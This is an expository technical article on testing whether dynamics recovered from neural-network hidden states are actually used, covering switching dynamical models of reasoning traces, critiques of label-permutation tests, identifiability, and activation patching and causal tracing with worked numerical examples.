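# Testing recovered dynamics in neural networks by swapping and transplanting internal states

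## What it takes to show that a network uses the dynamics found in it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations, and anyone with access to it can record the intermediate results. These numbers change from step to step as the network works through a text, a maze or a game. Fitting a small model to the changes can help make sense of them. The model has a few variables and a rule for how they change, in place of thousands of numbers and billions of weights. Neuroscientists routinely fit such models to brain recordings, and some researchers now use them to study the reasoning of large language models.

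The small model is the researcher's description, and it may predict the recorded numbers well even if it has nothing to do with how the network arrives at its answers. To test this, researchers replace some of the internal numbers in the middle of a run and look at what the network does next.

### The states that researchers record and replace

A network consists of layers that run one after another. Each layer takes in a vector, which is a list of numbers, and produces another. The vector a layer produces for a given input is called its hidden state, because it is neither the network's input nor its final output. A language model has one hidden state for each token (a word or a piece of a word) at each layer, so a 32-layer model processing 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states.

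Most current language models are transformers, whose layers share a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. For each token, it starts as the vector that represents the token, and every layer computes something from the total and adds the result back in. The total has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can store different information along different directions, where a direction is a fixed weighted combination of those numbers. Whatever a layer adds stays in the total until a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it. Much of the difficulty in showing that a network uses the dynamics found in it comes from this.

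Attention passes information from one token to another. At each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The better the current token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of the earlier token's value goes into the current token's residual stream. The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. This cache grows with every token the model processes or generates (*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, 2026).

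A recurrent network carries a recurrent state of fixed size and updates it at each step by a rule of the form s(t) = F(s(t−1), x(t)), where x(t) is the new input. The past can affect the output only through s(t). Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, point out that a transformer fits this formula only if the "state" includes the whole key-value cache. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes the transformer this way, with the cache as the memory and the residual stream as the computation of the current step.

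The word "state" covers very different amounts of a network. Copying the full recurrent state from one run to another transfers everything the network has kept of its past. Copying the residual stream at one layer and one token transfers much less, because the cached keys and values of all the earlier tokens stay as they were. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) also describes how activity in a transformer flows only upward through the layers and onward to later tokens. A change to the output of layer 20 can directly affect layer 21 and above, at the same token and at later ones. It can affect layer 5 only through the text, when the model emits a token that then becomes part of its own input.

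Researchers also compare networks with each other, usually two checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. The base checkpoint comes from the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on narrower material or towards a narrower goal, and save a second checkpoint. The *Olmo 3* (2025) release, for instance, includes checkpoints from every stage of training, among them a base model and a "Think" model trained from it to write out its reasoning before it answers. Two such checkpoints normally have the same arrangement of layers and vectors of the same length, so a researcher can at least put a vector from one into the other.

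### How researchers recover dynamics

To recover a network's dynamics, a researcher records an internal state at regular points along a run, compresses each recorded vector to a few numbers, and fits a rule that gives the next compressed state from the present one. In the simplest version, which *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes for neural recordings, the rule is linear. It multiplies the present state by a fixed matrix and adds a contribution from outside input.

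An invented example shows what comes out. Suppose a language model solves a word problem in six sentences. A researcher records the residual stream at the last token of each sentence, 4,096 numbers every time, and compresses each vector to a single number z, its position along the direction in which the vectors differ most. The six values are 0, 4, 6, 7, 3.5 and 1.75. No single straight-line rule does well here; the best one accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the next value. Two rules with a switch between them fit exactly:

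- regime A: z(t+1) = 0.5 · z(t) + 4, which pulls z up towards 8;
- regime B: z(t+1) = 0.5 · z(t), which pulls z down towards 0.

Regime A covers the first three steps and regime B the last two. The researcher sees from the text that the model calculates in the first four sentences and checks its result in the last two, and names the regimes "calculating" and "checking".

Five steps are too few to prove anything, because two lines and a free choice of when to switch will fit almost any short series. A serious study would fit the same kind of model to many traces, estimate how likely each regime is to follow the other, and test the predictions on traces left out of the fit. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) proposes a model of this kind for the sentence-level hidden states of language models. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse,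 Lan and colleagues (2026) fit another, a switching dynamical system, to reasoning traces.

All such models assume that the present state is enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* calls this the central assumption of the approach. It holds by construction for the full state of a recurrent network, given its future inputs, but it can hold only approximately for a compressed slice of a transformer's residual stream, because the slice leaves out the cache.

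### Why a good fit does not show use

A single rule for the whole run, z(t+1) = 0.5 · z(t) + u(t), fits the same six numbers exactly as well as the two regimes do. Here u is an outside input that equals 4 while the text is full of arithmetic and 0 afterwards. Under this rule the network has no internal switch, and the shift in z comes from the change in the text. More recordings of the same kind can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same values at every step.

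Neuroscientists know that different dynamics can produce trajectories an observer cannot tell apart. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three models of how a brain reaches a decision: one in which input drives activity that otherwise decays to a resting point, one that adds up evidence without loss, and one that falls into either of two stable states. Interventions help to distinguish them, but only if the true mechanism is among the kinds of model the researcher considers. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a model with the wrong dynamics can reconstruct neural activity almost perfectly, and that models with features absent from the real system often score better than models without them, even on held-out data.

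Even if the rule is right and z moves as the two regimes predict, the network may not use z. Information is decodable from a state if a probe, a small model trained on recorded states, can recover it. The network uses the information if changing it in the state would change what the network does. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that information can be decodable without being used, with the example of a tiny network that adds three numbers i, j and k. Its middle layer has three units. The first computes i + j, the second i + j + k, and the third k. The output multiplies the three units by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results.

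When the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, this network's units hold 5, 9 and 4, and its output is 9. The network does not add the first two numbers and then add the third, although probe results suggest that it does. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j without error, and a probe on the third recovers k without error. But the first unit's output weight is zero, so setting that unit to 50 leaves the output at 9.

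The same gap appears in larger networks that were not designed to have it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials on which a language model gave the wrong answer. In one setting, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right answer on 74 per cent of these trials, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. The correct value was present in the last layer but did not determine the output. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found that, in the language model BERT, how well a probe recovers a property is not correlated with how much that property matters to the model's task.

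There is a general reason to expect this: in a deterministic model, as Sion (2026) notes in *Before the Choice*, the complete input constrains every later activation. A good enough probe may therefore recover from the hidden states a property that a reader could work out from the text, such as whether a solution has reached its checking stage. In the invented example, z might be only a running measure of how many digits the recent text contains, produced by an early layer and used by no later layer, and the two regimes would fit just as well.

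A network can also use information that probes read only poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects. They found vectors in its middle layers that changed the count when copied between images, although probes could read the count from them only poorly. An intervention can also fail even though the network uses the information, because a state may hold two copies of it. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes a case where the probe learns to read one copy and the network relies on the other. Editing the probe's copy then has no effect, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the information. A failed intervention is evidence only that the network does not use the particular directions the researcher changed.

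### Four claims and the tests that bear on them

"The network uses the recovered dynamics" can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs. Four claims, from the weakest to the strongest, cover most of what researchers assert:

1. Prediction: the fitted model predicts the network's states. To test this, the researcher leaves the network alone and damages the fitted model, for instance by shuffling which regime applies at which step, to see how much worse its predictions become.
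2. Dependence: the network's output depends on the recovered part of the state. The researcher changes that part during a run, often by activation patching, which overwrites it with values recorded from another run, and looks for a change in the output.
3. Sufficiency: the recovered part is enough to produce the behaviour. The researcher copies that part, and nothing else, from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not, and looks for the behaviour itself.
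4. Transfer: the recovered part does the same work in another network. The researcher transplants it and looks for the same effect there.

The step from the first claim to the second is the largest. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places evidence about networks on a ladder, with associations at the bottom, the effects of interventions in the middle, and statements about what would have happened in one particular case at the top. Evidence from one rung is not enough to justify a claim on the next, so even very accurate predictions do not show that a network depends on the recovered dynamics. Interventions also have limits. If changing some activations makes a model refuse a request, Joshi and colleagues accept that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal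 mechanism.

Dependence is easy to show, because a large enough disturbance to almost any part of a network will change its output. Sufficiency is harder to show. If z carries the checking regime, setting z to a value from the checking phase should make the model check its work, not just write worse arithmetic. But a sufficient part need not be necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the case of two components that can each produce the right answer alone. Restoring one of them repairs a corrupted run, but corrupting one of them in a healthy run does no harm because the other is still intact.

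Success on a later claim does not make the earlier ones true either. Recovered *dynamics* include a rule for how the state changes, and an intervention can change behavior as predicted even if that rule is wrong. Suppose a researcher sets z to 6 in regime B, where the fitted model predicts that z will be 3 at the next sentence and 1.5 at the one after. If the network does start to check its work but z jumps to 5 and stays there, the researcher has found a direction that affects behavior but has the wrong rule for how z changes. To support the rule, an experiment has to track the states after the intervention as well as the final answer.

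Transfer needs its own evidence because two networks can hold the same information and use it differently. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a direction, computed from a base model's activations, that makes the fine-tuned reasoning model backtrack, meaning it abandons a line of thought and returns to an earlier point. Adding the same direction to the base model produces no backtracking.

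## Tests that change only the fitted model

Prediction is the only one of the four claims that a researcher can test after the network has finished running, by damaging the fitted model or scrambling the recordings. Harrasse and colleagues ran several such tests on language models. They call one of them, a "state-swap ablation", a causal intervention, although it doesn't swap anything inside a network.

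### A switching model of reasoning traces

Harrasse and colleagues studied what changes inside a language model when developers fine-tune it to reason. They paired each of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with a version trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. A fourth pair, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, added a larger model size. The models wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). Each set contained between 500 and 7,473 problems. The researchers split every solution into sentences and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each sentence, at a single layer.

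They compressed these vectors with an encoder called CEBRA, which *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (2022) introduced for brain recordings. The encoder is a neural network that learns from pairs. Each sentence has a positive partner, which is a neighbouring sentence of the same solution, and many negative partners, which are distant sentences or sentences from other solutions. Training minimises

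−log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ) ) ],

where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the compressed vectors of the sentence, its positive partner and its negative partners, all scaled to length one, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when z points in nearly the same direction as z⁺ and away from every z⁻. Consecutive sentences therefore tend to end up close together, which could by itself make the compressed states look persistent.

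To the compressed traces the researchers fitted a switching dynamical system. At every sentence t it has a regime s(t), one of K possibilities, and a continuous state z(t):

- P(s(t+1) = j | s(t) = i) = T(i, j)
- z(t+1) = Aₖ z(t) + bₖ + ε(t), where k = s(t) and the noise ε(t) comes from a normal distribution with covariance Σₖ

The transition matrix T gives the probability of moving from each regime to every other, and its diagonal gives the probabilities of staying in the same regime. Each regime has its own linear map Aₖ, offset bₖ and noise. The invented word-problem trace with its "calculating" and "checking" regimes came from a one-dimensional system of this kind, with A = 0.5 in both regimes, offsets of 4 and 0, and no noise.

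The regimes are hidden, so the fit has to estimate the labels and the maps together. Expectation-maximisation alternates between the two. With the maps held fixed, it computes the probability of each regime at each sentence. It then refits each regime's map by least squares, weighting every sentence by that probability, and re-estimates T from the expected number of switches. Harrasse and colleagues ran 50 rounds and labelled each sentence with its most probable regime. To choose the number of regimes, K, they fitted models with different values of K and took the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC is −2 times the log-likelihood plus a penalty equal to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the number of observations.

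### Permuting the regime labels

The state-swap ablation starts from a finished fit:

1. Predict each next compressed state from the present one, using the map that belongs to the present label. Compute R², the share of the variance in the next state that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse than that.
2. Keep all the maps as they are and shuffle the labels, so that many sentences now get another regime's map. Compute R² again.
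3. Repeat the shuffle 50 times, average the results, and report how far R² has fallen.

The paper describes the shuffle in two slightly different ways. The main text refers to randomly permuted assignments, which could mean shuffling the labels among the sentences. The appendix permutes the K labels themselves, so that, for example, every sentence in regime 1 gets the map of regime 3. In either version, some sentences keep the right map by chance.

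R² fell for every model and problem set, and more in late layers than in early ones. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the regimes are "genuinely distinct dynamical modes rather than spurious clustering" and that this structure consolidates with depth.

The test runs after the network has written its solutions, and it changes none of the network's activations. A large fall in R² shows that the K fitted maps differ and that the labels assign them sensibly to sentences. It can't show that the network has regimes or that its answers depend on them. The paper's only evidence of dependence is its transplantation experiment, which intervenes on the running network.

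A system with no regimes can pass the test easily. Draw z at random between −1 and 1, and let the next value be z². There is one rule and nothing hidden. A single straight line fitted to such pairs comes out flat and has an R² of 0. Now fit one line to each half of the range and call the halves regimes:

- negative z: next value = −z − 1/6;
- positive z: next value = z − 1/6.

R² is 1 − 1/16, or 0.94, with the correct labels and about −14 with the labels exchanged. At z = 0.8, for example, the true next value is 0.64, the correct line predicts 0.63 and the wrong one predicts −0.97. A random permutation of the two labels leaves both in place half the time, so the average R² after permutation is about −6.6, and the researcher would report a fall of 7.5.

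Harrasse and colleagues support a small number of regimes by showing that the gain over a single linear map rises as K goes from one to a few and then levels off. The parabola example also produces a curve that rises steeply and levels off, although its system has a single rule. If K lines cover equal stretches of the parabola, R² is 1 − 1/K⁴, which gives 0, 0.94, 0.988 and 0.996 for one to four lines.

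The same situation arises in real studies. In *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016) fitted a switching model to data from the Lorenz system, three smooth equations whose solution circles in one region for a while, then moves to another and circles there. The equations contain no switch, but the model divided the motion into two discrete states, one for each region, with a linear rotation in each. This was a useful approximation, and they presented it as one. They used a variant in which the chance of switching depends on the continuous state. In the standard model, which Harrasse and colleagues use, it depends only on the current discrete state, so the model cannot learn that a switch happens whenever the continuous state enters a certain area. Linderman and colleagues also generated data from a standard model, and it looked quite unlike the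 Lorenz motion.

In both the parabola and the Lorenz system, the current state already determines the label. A regime is hidden in a stronger sense if its label improves on the prediction of the best single function of z(t), linear or nonlinear. Permuting labels cannot test this, because the wrong regime's map usually predicts worse than a model with no regimes. Refitting the model without regimes is a fairer test. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, a model with four regimes reached an R² of 0.74 on held-out traces, compared with 0.58 for a model with one. Harrasse and colleagues found a smaller gain over one linear map, between 0.035 and 0.116 in the twelve fits they tabulate for GSM8K and MATH-500. The gain was larger for the base checkpoint than for the reasoning checkpoint in all six pairs, averaging 0.080 against 0.048. This fits poorly with their thesis that reasoning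 fine-tuning makes the regimes richer.

A linear model is still a weak baseline. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* also compares a three-regime switching model with a small recurrent network, which can learn nonlinear rules, on traces in which misleading prompts shift what a language model affirms. On Llama-2-70B, the switching model scored 0.72, while the recurrent network scored 0.48 according to the paper's table and about 0.57 according to its text. This is better evidence for switching than any permutation of labels, though the recurrent network may have scored lower only because it was poorly trained.

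The labels can also contain hindsight. Harrasse and colleagues compute the label of sentence t from the complete trace, which includes z(t+1), the value that the label then helps to predict. In an extreme case, hindsight alone produces an impressive result. Suppose the successive values are independent standard normal noise and the label records whether the next value will be positive. Predicting 0.80 under one label and −0.80 under the other gives an R² of 0.64, and exchanging the labels gives −1.91. The prediction formula in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* avoids this problem by using regime probabilities that depend only on the states so far. It is hard to say how much hindsight the labels of Harrasse and colleagues contain, because their equations are inconsistent about whether the label at t governs the step into sentence t or the step out of it.

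### Controls on sentence order, encoder, prior and correctness

Harrasse and colleagues also checked whether their own methods might have produced the regimes. In one control, they shuffled the sentences of each trace before fitting the switching model and left the encoder unchanged. For the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, the average stretch of sentences in one regime shrank from 6.12 to 2.14, and the gain over a single linear map fell from +0.049 to −0.250. The gain turned negative in all twelve tabulated fits. This limits the concern about hindsight, since labels chosen with full knowledge of the next state would have improved the predictions on shuffled traces too.

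The control shows that the fit depends on the order of the sentences. However, shuffling destroys every kind of order, including a steady drift from the problem statement to the answer, so the control cannot distinguish regimes from drift. It also doesn't show that the network depends on the order. Testing that requires shuffling the text the network reads, as *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) did with finished reasoning texts. Models could still extract the answer when the lines were in random order. Even with all the words scrambled across the whole text, accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition was 77.67 per cent for OLMo-3.1-32B and 89.67 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1-671B, far above their accuracy without the reasoning text. These results don't conflict with the control, because extracting an answer from written reasoning is a different task from producing the reasoning.

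To control for the encoder's preference for neighbours, the researchers retrained it with positive partners drawn at random from non-adjacent sentences of the same solution, then fitted five regimes to the traces in their true order. The reasoning checkpoint still had the higher average chance of staying in a regime in all 12 combinations of model and problem set. On GSM8K, this average fell from 0.74 to 0.50 for the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 0.82 to 0.76 for the reasoning version. On MATH-500, the gap between the same two versions shrank to 0.01 (0.65 against 0.66). The encoder therefore affects how persistent the regimes look, but it does not create the whole difference between checkpoints. Principal component analysis, a linear compression that uses no pairs, also preserved the general difference, although it broke the traces into more and shorter-lived regimes.

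The third control varied what the paper calls a persistence prior, a constant κ added to every expected transition count when the fit re-estimates the transition matrix. Harrasse and colleagues tried κ = 0, 0.1, 1 and 5 and found almost no effect. Across 24 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, the effective number of regimes (which counts a rarely used regime as less than one) changed by at most 0.10. But this prior does not favour persistence. It adds the same κ to every entry, which pulls each row of the matrix towards equal probabilities. If a model with five regimes stays put in 80 of 100 transitions, κ = 5 turns the estimate of 0.80 into 85/125, or 0.68. A prior that favours persistence adds extra weight to staying, as *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization* (2009) does. The control therefore shows that the results are robust to κ, but it was meant to exclude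 a risk that this prior does not pose.

Finally, reasoning models solve more problems, so their traces might differ only because correct solutions look different from failed ones. Harrasse and colleagues repeated the analysis on GSM8K problems that both members of a pair had solved:

| Pair | Problems | Average stretch in one regime, base / reasoning | Average chance of staying, base / reasoning |
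|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1,065 | 2.18 / 4.73 sentences | 0.56 / 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,116 | 2.86 / 8.65 sentences | 0.71 / 0.90 |

The length and style of the solutions might still explain the difference, though their correctness does not. A model that uses four sentences for a calculation will show longer stretches than one that uses a single sentence, even if both work the same way internally. These fits also used five regimes for both checkpoints, a choice that is risky according to a theorem in the same paper.

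### When regimes and their persistence are identifiable

A model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. Regimes can be identifiable only up to relabelling, because renaming them together with their rules leaves the distribution unchanged. The permutation test does have an effect because it moves the labels without moving the rules. Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, proved that a broad class of switching models is identifiable up to relabelling. The proof requires that the noise is Gaussian, that the rules are analytic (a strong form of smoothness), and that no two regimes share the same rule. Under these conditions, enough data determine the number of regimes, their rules and the transition matrix. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential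 Families* (2026) treats a wider class of models, and *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a similar proof for recurrent switching models.

All these theorems assume that a switching model generated the data. They guarantee that a researcher can find the regimes if there are any, but they guarantee nothing in a case like the parabola. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge this. They present their version of the theorem as conditions under which the recovered regimes would be meaningful, and do not claim that a language model's activations meet them exactly. Their version also assumes that the researcher knows the right number of regimes.

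They then prove what goes wrong if the researcher fits too many. Suppose the data come from two regimes, A and B, each active half the time, and each with a chance of 0.9 of continuing at the next step. Someone fits three regimes. The fit can split B into two clones, B1 and B2, with identical maps and noise. As long as the total chances of entering, leaving and remaining in B stay the same, the three-regime model generates exactly the same data however often it hops between the clones, and so has exactly the same likelihood. The measured persistence does depend on the hopping:

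- the model never moves between B1 and B2: 0.9;
- whenever it remains in B, it picks B1 or B2 at random: 0.45 + 0.225 = 0.675;
- it alternates strictly between them: 0.45.

In general, the loss of persistence equals the share of time spent in the split regime, times the chance of remaining in it, times the average chance of changing clones while there. The likelihood is the same in all these cases, so when K is too large the data do not determine how persistent the regimes are. Such solutions also occur in practice. *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, a paper on identifying who speaks when in a recording, reports that fitted models had redundant states and switched rapidly among them.

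The BIC penalises clones for their extra parameters and would normally reject them if the data came from a small switching model, but real data rarely do. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) simulated data from two states and added complications that the fitted models left out, such as outliers or differences between individuals. The extra states then "mop up" the neglected structure, and the BIC tends to select too many. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) adds that a fit with surplus states has no unique best solution, which violates an assumption behind the BIC. Harrasse and colleagues report that the BIC selects more regimes for reasoning models. Those models may have more regimes, or their traces may just be more complicated.

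Fixing K at five for both checkpoints avoids that problem and runs into the clones. In the paper's main comparison, where K can differ between checkpoints, the base checkpoint is the *more* persistent one in four of the 12 combinations that the encoder control also covers. With five regimes for everyone, all four reverse:

| Pair and problems | Effective regimes in the base model | Chance of staying, K free: base / reasoning | Chance of staying, K = 5: base / reasoning |
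|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K | 3.6 | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SVAMP | 2.4 | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 2.0 | 0.88 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 2.0 | 0.89 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.85 |

The base models in these rows use only two to four regimes, so five are probably too many for them, and the theorem allows persistence to fall in this way. This does not prove that clones caused the reversals, since the two sets of fits may differ in other ways. The choice of layer is an unlikely explanation, because the base model is also more persistent in all four cases when Harrasse and colleagues average over layers.

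The measure they call their most consistent evidence has a related weakness. It is the average distance between the rows of the transition matrix and a row of equal probabilities, and it rose with fine-tuning in every model family. With K regimes, its maximum is 1 − 1/K, so it can reach 0.8 with five regimes but only 0.5 with two. When there are two regimes and both have the same chance of staying, the measure equals that chance minus 0.5. For the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, this gives 0.38, which matches the paper. The reasoning version scores 0.57 although it stays in its regimes less often, because it has more of them. The measure is also higher for reasoning models when every model has five regimes, but clones may be lowering the base models' scores in that comparison.

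### Predicting one model's traces with another's fit

A fitted model might also predict traces it was not fitted to. Harrasse and colleagues first tested this across problem sets. They trained one encoder on GSM8K, fitted four regimes to each set separately, matched up the regimes, and compared the transition matrices. GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro had similarity scores of at least 0.85 out of 1, and scores for MATH-500 were lower. But if every regime in two models has the same chance p of continuing, the score cannot fall below p, even if their transitions between different regimes are completely different. The chances of continuing were around 0.8, so a score of 0.85 is little evidence that the transitions match. The stronger evidence is that a model fitted to one of the three similar sets still predicted the others better than a single linear map did.

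Fits carry over less well across different models. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, a switching model fitted to Llama-2-70B's GSM8K traces had an R² of 0.73 on traces of the same kind and 0.65 on the same model's answers to StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. The switching model's R² was 0.48 on Mistral-7B's GSM8K traces.

For each pair of checkpoints, Harrasse and colleagues applied the fit from the base checkpoint to reasoning traces and the fit from the reasoning checkpoint to base traces. They expressed each loss in R² as a fraction of the R² that the target checkpoint's own fit achieves. The loss averaged 25.1 per cent on reasoning traces and 17.4 per cent on base traces, and it was larger on reasoning traces in all six settings. They infer that the dynamics of reasoning models remain partly compatible with base models, while base dynamics miss some of the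 organisation in reasoning traces.

The asymmetry depends on the division. The absolute losses, recomputed from their results, are these:

| Pair and problems | Reasoning traces: own fit → base fit | Loss | Base traces: own fit → reasoning fit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K | 0.455 → 0.333 | 0.122 | 0.649 → 0.491 | 0.158 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SVAMP | 0.463 → 0.331 | 0.132 | 0.557 → 0.479 | 0.078 |
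| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.242 → 0.182 | 0.060 | 0.452 → 0.355 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 0.239 → 0.188 | 0.051 | 0.507 → 0.438 | 0.069 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.414 → 0.301 | 0.113 | 0.548 → 0.456 | 0.092 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SVAMP | 0.475 → 0.372 | 0.103 | 0.577 → 0.495 | 0.082 |
| Average | 0.381 → 0.285 | 0.097 | 0.548 → 0.452 | 0.096 |

On average the two losses are practically equal, and in three of the six settings base traces lose more. The percentage loss is larger for reasoning traces because their R² is lower to begin with, so the same loss is a larger fraction of it. Dividing by the variance that the target's own fit leaves unexplained would be just as reasonable, and it reverses the average result, since the unexplained variance grows by about 17 per cent for reasoning traces and 22 per cent for base traces.

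In every row, without any division, the fit from the reasoning checkpoint predicts base traces better than it predicts the reasoning traces it came from. For Llama-3.1-8B on SVAMP, for example, it scores 0.438 on base traces and 0.239 on reasoning traces. Base traces are easier to predict, and that alone could make a fit from another checkpoint look compatible with them.

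## Swapping whole states between two runs of one network

Researchers usually test dependence and sufficiency by activation patching. The simplest form copies the whole state at a chosen place from one run into another, without training anything or choosing particular directions.

### Running a swap

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". With the Eiffel Tower as the donor, the procedure is:

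1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save its internal states.
2. Run it on the recipient prompt and record the output.
3. Run the recipient prompt again, but overwrite the state at one site (say, layer 12 at the last token of the landmark's name) with the donor's state from the same site. All later layers then compute as usual.
4. Compare the output with that of step 2.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other sites.

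If the model now answers "Paris", the copied state carried enough information to change the answer.

Several lines of research use this procedure under different names. One is causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied it to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They measured a component's indirect effect by keeping "nurse" in the text and giving the component its value from the "man" run. They measured its direct effect by changing the text to "man" and holding the component at its "nurse" value. They also studied attention heads, the separate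 units that carry out attention within each layer. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, swapping 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as swapping all 144.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, called the same operation an interchange intervention and scored it more strictly. Their model, a version of BERT, judged whether one sentence implies another. They wrote a small algorithm that stores how two words are related (every pug is a dog, but not the reverse) and reverses the verdict if the sentence contains a negation. For every swap, the algorithm predicts that the verdict will flip if donor and recipient differ in the word relation and stay the same otherwise. They made about 7 million swaps at one site, one for each pair of examples, and found four groups of examples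 within which the predictions held. The largest group had 98 examples out of roughly 2,600, a total inferred from the number of pairs, though their search may have missed larger groups.

A fitted regime model could replace the algorithm, since it also predicts the effect of swapping states. Such predictions can be very specific. In the three-number addition task of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, suppose one site stores the sum of the first two numbers. Copying that site's state from a run on 4, 5 and 6 into a run on 1, 2 and 3 should then produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is not the right answer to either problem.

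Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a variant called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added random noise to the vectors representing the subject of a factual prompt, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. They then restored one undamaged state at a time. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss.

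### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Meng and colleagues took the donor state from the clean run, in which the model behaves normally, and put it into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising tests whether the state is necessary, by putting a corrupted state into a clean run and checking whether the behaviour breaks.

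The two directions can give opposite results. For example, a network might have two components, A and B, which both output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Its output could be either A AND B, which is 1 only if both are 1, or A OR B, which is 1 if at least one of them is.

| Run | Output of A AND B | Output of A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 0 | 1 |
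| Clean, with A corrupted | 0 | 1 |

In the AND network, A is necessary but not sufficient: corrupting it breaks the output, but restoring it alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. In the OR network, either component is enough, so A is sufficient but not necessary. Only restoring components one at a time would miss both components of the AND network, and only corrupting them one at a time would miss both components of the OR network.

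If the two prompts have different answers, one swap can test both necessity and sufficiency. Suppose a researcher copies a state from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. A fall in the score of "Paris" suggests that the original state was necessary for that answer, and a rise in the score of "Rome" suggests that the copied state is sufficient for the other. It therefore helps to report the two scores separately.

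Finding that a state is sufficient to restore an answer also gives little evidence of how the network computed that state. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer activates on the combination. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value already contains the result of the head's copying. The same applies to a state from the end of a reasoning trace, which already contains the result of earlier steps.

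### Measuring the effect

The usual measure is the logit difference, or LD. Here it is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", before the model converts scores into probabilities. To compare sites and prompts, Zhang and Nanda normalise it:

recovery = (LD after the swap − LD of the recipient) / (LD of the donor − LD of the recipient)

If the LD is 3 in the donor run, −2 in the recipient run and 1 after the swap, the recovery is (1 + 2)/(3 + 2), or 0.6. A recovery of 0 means the swap left the LD unchanged, and 1 means it had the full effect of changing the prompt. The recovery is negative if the swap pushes the model further towards "Rome", and it can exceed 1. If the two runs have nearly the same LD, the denominator is close to 0 and the ratio is unreliable.

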